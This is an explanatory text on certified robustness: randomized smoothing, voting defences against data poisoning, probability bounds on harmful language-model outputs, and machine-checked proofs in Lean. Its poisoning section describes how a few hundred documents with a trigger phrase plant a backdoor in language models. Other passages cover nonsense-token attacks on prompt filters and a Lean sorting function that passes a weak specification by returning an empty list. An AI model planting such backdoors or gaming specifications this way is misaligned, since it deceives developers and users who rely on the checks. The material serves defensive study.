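Let f be an ordinary classifier, such as the digit program. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that f is most likely to give. Cohen and colleagues certify its answer in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
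3. Compute p, a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the candidate's true share of the vote.
4. If p is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The certificate is the claim that g gives the same class to every input less than R away in L2 distance. The second batch has to be fresh because the first was used to pick the candidate.

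With σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001, the radius depends on the vote as follows:

| Votes for the winner | p | R |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The last row gives the greatest length that 100,000 votes can certify. Even if f gave the same class to every possible image, that length would be only 1.91, and a million votes would raise it only to 2.17. A change of length 1 could turn one black pixel white or alter 100 pixels by 0.1 each.

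The error probability applies to each image separately, so if 10,000 images go through this procedure, up to ten could be expected to receive a false certificate.

### Why a small change cannot overturn a large majority

Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance d in some direction. The vote at the original input shows only that f gives the winning class to at least a share p of the noisy copies. The proof therefore uses the worst classifier consistent with this fact, which is the one whose winning class loses the most votes when the noisy copies move with the input.

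That classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. It gives the losing class exactly those images that the move makes relatively more likely. (The argument is close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.) For a share of p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − d away, so the winner's share is

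```
Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)
```

The winner's guaranteed share of the vote stays above 1/2 as long as the length of the change, d, is less than the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example with 99,000 votes, a change of length 1 leaves the winner with at least 61% of the vote.

Nobody can certify a larger radius from p and σ alone, because f might be this worst classifier. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size. As with any test of the running program, rounding inside the network does not invalidate the certificate.

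### What the certificate costs and leaves out

The certificate is for g, the majority vote, so a company that certifies g but deploys f alone has no guarantee. Running the vote is slow: Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An answer without a certificate needs fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 of them, but the program abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also make the program abstain more often by pushing images towards a near tie.

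More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

The base classifier must also classify noisy inputs accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, smoothing a network trained without noise gave 8.4% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Training with noise raised accuracy to 63.4%. Alternatively, a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise, can clean each noisy copy before it is passed to an ordinary classifier.

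The radius limits the length of a change, so it is poorly suited to attacks that alter every pixel slightly. If each of D values changes by ε, the length of the change is ε√D. The earlier specification for the digit program let all 784 pixels change by 0.1, so a certificate would need a radius of 2.8, well above the ceiling of 1.91. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a radius of 1.14 covers a change of only 0.003 in each, less than one of the 255 steps in a value's range.

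Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, so σ can grow with resolution. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, but this helps only to the extent that neighbouring pixels carry the same information.

Floating-point rounding can break the guarantee when the program adds noise to an image. The proof assumes that any noisy copy of one image could also have come from a nearby image. Suppose noise moves a pixel from 0.5 to near 0. The noise must be close to −0.5, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are at least 2^−25 apart, so the noisy pixel is a multiple of 2^−25. If the pixel had started at 0, its noisy value would be the noise itself, which can lie between these multiples and so could not have come from a pixel at 0.5.

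A classifier that detects such traces across hundreds of pixels could tell two nearby images apart and vote differently on them. The vote would be almost unanimous for each image, and both certificates would be false. An ordinary network is unlikely to learn to do this, but a dishonest supplier could build it in. For images with 256 levels per colour, the program can prevent this by rounding the noise to whole steps and adding it in integer arithmetic. The sum is then exact, and the proof applies because rounding the noisy image counts as part of f.

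Small changes to the voting procedure can also invalidate the radius. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined systems that discard some noisy copies, for instance those on which the classifier is unsure. Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten, and one class wins 90% of the rest. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. But only 9% of all copies voted for the winner, and up to 1% voted for a rival. The move can change how many copies survive as well as how they vote. A valid formula uses the shares of all copies:

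```
R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.25
```

Khilji and colleagues did a case study of a published confidence filter and found verified changes of class inside radii computed in the first way. The usual formula is still correct if the set of retained inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

### Certified accuracy and cheaper certificates in 2026

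Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved since 2019, mostly through better base classifiers and different noise. The figures below all use σ = 0.5. The first three come from Lin and colleagues, and the last comes from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), which gives no figure for a radius of 1.0.

| Smoothed classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
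|---|---|---|---|
| One network trained with noise | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| Several networks combined | 61.2% | 50.1% | 39.6% |
| UCAN, with asymmetric noise | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
| Diffusion model, then a large vision transformer | 59.4% | 51.6% | – |

Asymmetric noise certifies an elongated region instead of a ball, so UCAN's radii may not be directly comparable with the others. The best deterministic method listed by Zargarbashi and colleagues certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.14 with a single run of the network.

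Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of the network runs. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, approximates the network near the input with a linear function to calculate how noise would spread the class scores. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and draws 100,000 votes from it without running the network. The time per ImageNet image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds.

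The approximation makes the method faster but weakens its guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of votes, but the method does not subtract the error from approximating those votes. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on part of the approximation error, but this limit contains an unspecified constant and is not used to calculate the radius.

The error appears large in the paper's own results. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method counts 75.2% of test images as robust at a radius of 1.0, whereas ordinary sampling certifies 0.0%. Even at radius 0, the figures are 85.4% and 8.4%. Ordinary sampling runs the real network on real noisy images, so the higher figures cannot describe the smoothed classifier in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, and a buyer should not accept them as certificates for it.

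Zargarbashi and colleagues instead openly weaken the guarantee. They replace the full certificate with a quick test of whether the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and choose a value at which the quick test rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejects. The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning that on average over future inputs, at most 5% both pass the quick test and get a different answer under attack than the unaltered image gets.

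To allow for attacks, the threshold has to meet a stricter limit on unaltered images. At radius r the limit is

```
Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)
```

With σ = 0.5, the allowed failure rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 0.08% at 0.75. The calibration formula always counts one extra failure, so with 500 images the lowest rate it can give is 1/501, or about 0.2%. This is above 0.08%, so the basic method certifies nothing at a radius of 0.75.

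At 0.14, the quick test reduced the work per image from 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 determine the class. Certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. At 0.5 it fell further, from 47.6% to 28.0%. Running the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image recovers the lost coverage but takes 829 runs on average.

The 5% is an average, like the coverage of conformal prediction. It holds if attackers alter images that arrive in the ordinary way, but not if they can choose which images to submit. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where an occasional false approval does little harm.

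### Voting over separate training sets

An attacker may also tamper with a model's training data, which is called poisoning. Adding noise to the whole training set gives very weak protection because the set has so many dimensions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that, for 13,007 images of digits, the largest certificate of this kind covered a total change of two pixels.

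Levine and Feizi's method divides the training examples into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing one example cannot move any others. Training must also be deterministic, so the method sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed. One inserted or deleted example then affects only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes.

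Suppose 1,000 models vote and the winner leads by 621 to 300, with 79 votes for other classes. After 160 insertions or deletions, each of which changes at most one vote, the winner still leads by at least 461 to 460, so no attack of that size can change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part of the training data, so the certificate covers only 80 altered examples.

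The owner does not have to know whether the training set is clean. If it contains at most 160 inserted examples, a model trained without them would give the same answer. The guarantee also covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must have no effect on models trained without poisoned data.

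The difficulty is that each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report the attack size that at least half the test images withstand:

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
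| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

A vote among k models cannot certify more than k/2 changes to the training data, so a large certificate requires splitting the data into many parts and training one model on each. Twenty examples per model were enough to learn digits but not CIFAR-10, so adding parts on CIFAR-10 reduced both accuracy and robustness.

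If the images are trustworthy and attackers can change only the labels, all the models can share what they learn from the unlabelled images. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels for at least half the test images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several models. There may not be room for much larger gains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures a general limit on robustness to poisoning and shows that, if the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the limit, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible.

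### Poisoned documents in language models

Poisoning matters particularly for language models because much of their training text comes from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, which would be a huge amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents.

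One data-poisoning study trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In later fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the amount of clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

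These results do not show that such a backdoor would survive in a released product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex behaviours may need more documents.

Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of at least 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. The largest model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, following their rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting those tokens equally among 501 models would give each about 519 million, which by the same rule suits a model with 26 million parameters. A developer would have to replace the one large model with 501 models, each about 500 times smaller.

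If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant, larger datasets would help this defence. With 100 times as much text, each part could train a model of 2.6 billion parameters. However, 250 documents were enough to poison an ordinary model, and an attacker could add more once a developer uses voting. Generating each token of an answer would also require running all 501 models.

Text generation creates another problem because the vote on each token depends on the tokens before it, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If poisoning changes the first word of an instruction from "Add" to "Pipette", the certificates for later words no longer apply, because they were computed with "Add" as the first word. A passage is therefore certified only against as many changes to the training data as its least robust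 token withstands.

Ghitu and Wicker also certify that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful token, which is often more useful than a guarantee that nothing changes. Suppose the 1,000 votes above are for the next token, and the harmful token has the remaining 79. An attacker can make the runner-up win by switching 161 models, but must switch 272 to make the harmful token win outright, with 351 votes against the original leader's 349.

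Ghitu and Wicker applied the method to post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. This stage uses much less data, and developers can fine-tune many copies of one model instead of training each from scratch. They certified an agent's choice of tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset, and also certified runs of eight tokens in models trained on human preferences. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The time needed to generate each answer is still a major obstacle. If all the copies start from the same model, the certificate does not cover poison in the text used to train that model.

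### Votes and checks on text inputs

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, but a program can delete words at random instead. Suppose it deletes each word with probability q, and an attacker replaces r words. With probability q^r the program deletes all the affected words, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − q^r of the votes. If the winning class had a share of at least p, it keeps at least

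```
p − (1 − q^r)
```

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the winner keeps at least 52% of the vote after six words are replaced, but replacing seven could overturn the result. The same bound holds for inserted or removed words. The drawback is that the classifier must classify a text's topic or tone from about one word in ten. Another option is to swap words at random for synonyms from a fixed list, but the certificate then covers only replacements on that list.

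Zargarbashi and colleagues report results for a related method on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The method certified the correct topic for 84.7% of stories against one inserted token, 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five.

These certificates are based on the number of edits, regardless of how the edits change the meaning. If inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a review, a classifier certified to keep its original, correct answer will get the edited review wrong. A paraphrase may keep the meaning but change too many words for any certificate to cover.

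A filter for harmful prompts can use a stricter rule than a majority vote. Suppose attackers append up to 20 nonsense tokens to a harmful request to confuse the filter. The system can check the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by removing 1 to 20 tokens from the end, and block the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the attack cannot succeed if the filter flags that request on its own.

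This guarantee needs no sampling and takes only 21 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly. Removing up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt gives 166,751 versions to check. Each extra check could also block a harmless prompt by mistake. The certificate does not cover a harmful request that the attacker has reworded.

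## Bounds and proofs for language models

The certificates for text above cover only attacks that change a limited number of words in a prompt. Buyers of a language model more often want to know how likely it is to give a harmful answer, and whether anyone can prove a limit on that probability. Methods for proving properties of small classifiers do not extend easily to proving such a limit.

### Why the classifier methods do not carry over

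Size is one obstacle to proofs about language models. The vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters, while language models have billions. Chaudhary and colleagues add that such proofs need access to the weights, which many companies keep private, and that each new architecture would need its own verifier.

Attention is another. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use attention to set how much each token draws on every other token. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, a "query" q and a "key" k. If each lies between −1 and 1, two valid linear upper bounds on their product are

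```
qk ≤ q − k + 1
qk ≤ k − q + 1
```

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The upper formula gives 3 and the lower one gives −1, but at q = −1 and k = 1 the two values are swapped. Taking the smaller value at every point gives a tighter bound, but that bound is no longer linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write this minimum with a ReLU so that verifiers can reuse the relaxations developed for ordinary networks. Their bounds were tighter on most tasks, but they tested only small sentiment classifiers, up to the size of TinyBERT.

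A language model's output is also random. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^165 possible responses of 32 tokens, and the model gives each some probability. Finally, there is no natural distance between prompts, because the number of words changed does not measure the change in meaning. Researchers have therefore mostly fixed the prompt, or a procedure for generating prompts, and tried to bound the probability that the response breaks a rule.

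### How BEAVER works

The verifier BEAVER, by Wadhwa and colleagues, needs a prompt, an oracle that passes or fails a complete response, and access to the model's next-token probabilities. It builds a tree of possible responses, starting from the empty one, and at each step picks the most probable sequence that it has not yet resolved. If that sequence is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token and adds a branch for each. If it is finished, the oracle judges it. At any point,

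```
lower bound on passing = total probability of responses that passed
upper bound on passing = 1 − total probability of responses that failed
```

Suppose a model knows only three tokens: "Sorry", a private email address, and a marker that ends the response. The oracle fails any response that contains the address. The next-token probabilities are:

| Response so far | "Sorry" | Address | End |
|---|---|---|---|
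| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Address | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sorry, address | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The probability of a sequence is the product along its path, so "Sorry" followed by the end marker has probability 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. If BEAVER may ignore sequences with a probability of 0.05 or less, it proceeds as follows:

| Step | Sequence picked | Probability | Action | Bounds on passing |
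|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1.00 | run model | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | Sorry | 0.60 | run model | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | Sorry, end | 0.48 | passes | 0.48 to 1 |
| 4 | Address | 0.30 | run model | 0.48 to 1 |
| 5 | Address, end | 0.27 | fails | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| 6 | End | 0.10 | passes | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| 7 | Sorry, address | 0.09 | run model | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| 8 | Sorry, address, end | 0.081 | fails | 0.58 to 0.649 |

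The chance of a leak on this prompt is therefore between 35.1% and 42%. These bounds are sound and need no confidence level, because every possible response is either already in the tree or continues exactly one unfinished branch, so BEAVER cannot miss any probability or count it twice. If BEAVER stopped earlier, the range would be wider but still sound.

In this example no later token can undo a leak, so BEAVER could also mark a branch as failed as soon as the address appears. It would then need two model runs instead of four and would narrow the range to 39–42%.

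BEAVER ignores sequences whose probability falls below a limit called the tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that builds the same kind of tree can reach a given tolerance with fewer model runs than BEAVER. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so every such method has to expand all the unfinished sequences above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. With a real vocabulary, BEAVER also discards the least likely tokens at each step, and it stays sound by allowing for the possibility that every sequence continuing from them would pass.

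### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the three oracles described earlier, for private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request with a system prompt designed to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the bounds proved the chance of a violation was above 10%, safe if the bounds proved it was at most 10%, and open otherwise.

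| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

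The comparison method sampled whole responses and added up the exact probability of each distinct one. Its bounds are also sound, but a repeated response adds no information, and each response takes one model run per token. On toxicity, BEAVER certified that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky, while sampling needed 4.4 times as many runs. On code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same verdicts because the models put most of their probability on a few short answers, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

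BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the two harder tasks. It is much better at proving that a prompt is risky than at proving that violations are rare. For Qwen3-4B on the coding prompts, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the average gap between the bounds from 39 to 15 percentage points, but raised the number of model runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. If that trend continued, narrowing the average gap to 0.1 points would take hundreds of billions of runs per prompt. By comparison, 3,000 sampled answers without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

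Harmless answers can be especially hard to certify because they can be phrased in many ways. For example, a refusal may have thousands of wordings, each with a probability below the tolerance, and together they can leave most of the probability unresolved.

The bounds apply to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's raw probabilities. Many products use a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens more strongly and so changes every number in the tree. Rounding also affects the results. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated some runs with a larger budget, the counts shifted by up to two prompts per category, partly because the server did not return exactly the same probabilities each time.

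### Bounds that can only show harm

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but add up only the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. To decide where to search, they take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, compute the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two groups, and favour branches whose activations point in that direction. This method isn't guaranteed to guide the search well, but the sum is still a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, because it includes only harmful responses.

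The resulting lower bounds can be extremely small. For a prompt asking Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of one ran from 0 to 5.2%. The tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the proved minimum was about 2 in 100 trillion. The Phi-4 result shows that harm is possible and gives developers an example to train against, but the true rate could still be one in a trillion or one in ten.

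A method of this kind can therefore prove a model unsafe but never safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of it and compared it with BEAVER on two models, using 50 prompts per task and the same budget. Their implementation certified 12 and 13 coding prompts as risky for the two models, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, it certified 6 and 20 prompts, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47.

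Some related tools calculate exact probabilities for a simplified version of text generation. LLMChecker, which Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keeps only the few most likely tokens at each step and sends the remaining probability to a dead end. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, only 12% is left after 20 tokens, and a result of "no biased text" applies only to that 12%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) proves that every path kept in such a simplified tree has its true probability, and that the chance of success in the tree is therefore a lower bound on the model's real chance of success.

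### From one prompt to a described set of prompts

A buyer needs to know about more than one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger set, so the number certified as risky gives a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole set. In the privacy task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each model, at 95% confidence. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but in its results the lowest bound for any model is 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

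These are lower bounds on risk. An upper bound also counts the open prompts as risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, the true number of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 155 to 275.

The privacy set contained 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests with 200 contexts each. A program generated the contexts from one template by inserting random pressure phrases, such as an instruction not to redact the address. The certificate covers those 10,000 prompts. It is much weaker evidence about requests for other people's addresses, because the 300 sampled prompts come from only 50 requests.

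Lumos, the language by Chaudhary and colleagues, makes such sets easier to define and inspect. The user describes scenarios as a graph and writes a short program that samples random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. To test conversations, for example, the user can make each node a harmful question and connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph then becomes a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next. The program also precisely defines what the certificate covers.

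Lumos can also call BEAVER on each prompt it draws. With this combination, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address. Wadhwa and colleagues report a minimum of 45% for the same model, but the two figures are not comparable because theirs is the share of prompts with a leak probability above 10%.

If real users write prompts outside the certified set, a proof of risk becomes weaker and a proof of safety may become almost worthless. Suppose 1% of a product's prompts come from the certified set. If at least 42% of that set is risky, then at least 0.42% of all prompts are risky. If the entire set were instead certified safe, the other 99% of prompts could still all be risky. A buyer with access to the weights can rewrite the Lumos program to resemble expected use and run the certification again, but the result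 won't cover prompts the buyer fails to anticipate.

### Proofs about a transformer's internals

Researchers have also tried to use an understanding of how a model works to prove claims about its behavior on all inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy and takes about 10^14 arithmetic operations.

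The models' attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number rises by one, and the layer then copies whatever it attends to most. Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of two smaller numbers distorts the output no more than the worse of the two would alone. One can therefore prove that a model is right on 50, 12, 30, 20 by checking only sequences that contain 50, end in 20, and include at most one of 12 and 30.

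This shortcut reduced the work to about 34 million operations, and the proof still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation, for instance by treating attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. A proof that needed about two million operations guaranteed 70.2%. Without a technique for adding bounds more carefully, the same kind of proof guaranteed only 34.9%.

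Shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation leaves out small parts of the model. The resulting errors partly cancel in the real model, but a proof has to assume the worst combination unless it can show why they cancel. Attention in this model depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation, which would make the problem worse in models with many layers.

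*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one might automate such proofs with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activations as combinations of learned features. Errors compound in this approach too when several features act on the same neuron, and the paper uses the size of these errors to measure how strongly the features interact.

Certificates for part of a larger model have a narrower scope. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose small version has 124 million parameters. They tried to prove that an attention head, one of several attention units in a layer, keeps attending most to the same token when every number in the input embeddings shifts slightly.

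Their method keeps the product of query and key as a quadratic formula instead of replacing it with linear bounds. It also uses the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the third weight is at least 0.2, so the first two sum to at most 0.8. Since the first is at least 0.5, the second is at most 0.3, and the first must exceed the second by at least 0.2.

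In GPT-2's first layer, with shifts of up to 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases. A search found no counterexample in 72.7%, so at most another 2.5% of cases could be certified. In the second layer, the method certified 47.9%, and the search found no counterexample in 78.1%. The results beyond the first layer depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. A search found no counterexamples to these certificates, but they are weaker evidence than a proof because the error term is an estimate.

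The method can test explanations of what an attention head does. Earlier research had identified two first-layer heads as detecting repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, and with shifts of up to 0.0005, the method certified one head in every sentence and the other in only one sentence. Inspecting single inputs would reveal part of this difference, although Zhang and colleagues say it would not. Even without any shift, the less stable head attended to the expected token in only 36 sentences, while the other did so in all 60.

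The certified shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. Typing a different word moves the input outside the certified region, so these certificates do not protect against altered prompts.

### Reasoning, tools and unrestricted prompts

BEAVER's experiments stopped at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, whereas a model that reasons before answering may write thousands. Wadhwa and colleagues partly avoided this problem by sampling 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounding only the answer that follows each chain. On the coding prompts, when a chain contained draft code that passed the oracle, the answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the model had not changed its plan, but the draft ended before the insecure line, so reading the reasoning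 would have missed the risk. The bounds hold for each sampled chain, but no proof covers all the chains a model might write.

Tools add uncertainty from outside the model. If an agent searches the web during a task, its next action depends on the page it receives, so a complete tree would need a branch and a probability for every possible page. Testers can still bound the whole agent's failure rate statistically.

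No method here covers all possible prompts. There are more than 10^103 prompts of 20 tokens alone. Many properties also can't be proved for all prompts because they don't hold for all of them. Chaudhary and colleagues regard some failures as inevitable across so many inputs, since attackers keep finding prompts that cause them. They therefore argue for certifying how often a model behaves well over a stated set of prompts.

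## Checking each output instead of the model

For some tasks, a buyer can require a proof with each output of a language model instead of a proof about the model itself. If the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, the buyer only has to check the proof. The buyer still has to trust the specification and the proof checker, but not the model.

### A program, a theorem and a small checker

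Lean, the proof assistant that TorchLean uses to check bounds on networks, is also a programming language, so one file can hold both a program and theorems about it. Suppose a buyer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. The buyer writes the theorem, and a model supplies the function and the proof:

```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
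```

The theorem states that no number in the output comes before a smaller one. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list is always in order, so the proof is correct and Lean accepts it. The buyer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The full specification is

```
(mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort xs).Perm xs
```

where "Perm" means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. The empty-list function does not satisfy this. The exact wording matters, because if the buyer had only required every item in each list to appear in the other, a function that turned [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] would still pass.

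In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project in 2013, describes how a kernel of a few thousand lines checks every step of every proof. The AI and the automated search tools can be arbitrarily complex, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow. The AI can then read the error and try again.

Most software is not written in Lean. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe how their tool, Rust-Prover, handles programs in the language Rust:

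1. A program or an agent restates the specification in a form the tool can read.
2. The tool translates the code and the specification into Lean.
3. A Lean command turns each specification into a theorem.
4. Automated tactics and agents write the proof, without changing the code or the theorem, and the kernel checks it.

One example program reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result is too large. The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here, the invariant is that continuing from the current state always leads to the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes.

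### How cheap proofs became

Proofs used to take far more work than most software could justify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. By 2009, proving it correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code.

Early results with language models were modest. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write small Lean programs and prove them correct, with up to 50 attempts at each proof. The models succeeded on 15% and 19% of the 189 tasks in one benchmark, and each completed only one of the 153 tasks in another. Models did better when they only had to restore missing hints in existing programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that completed 92.7% of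 the 782 proofs in a benchmark of that kind.

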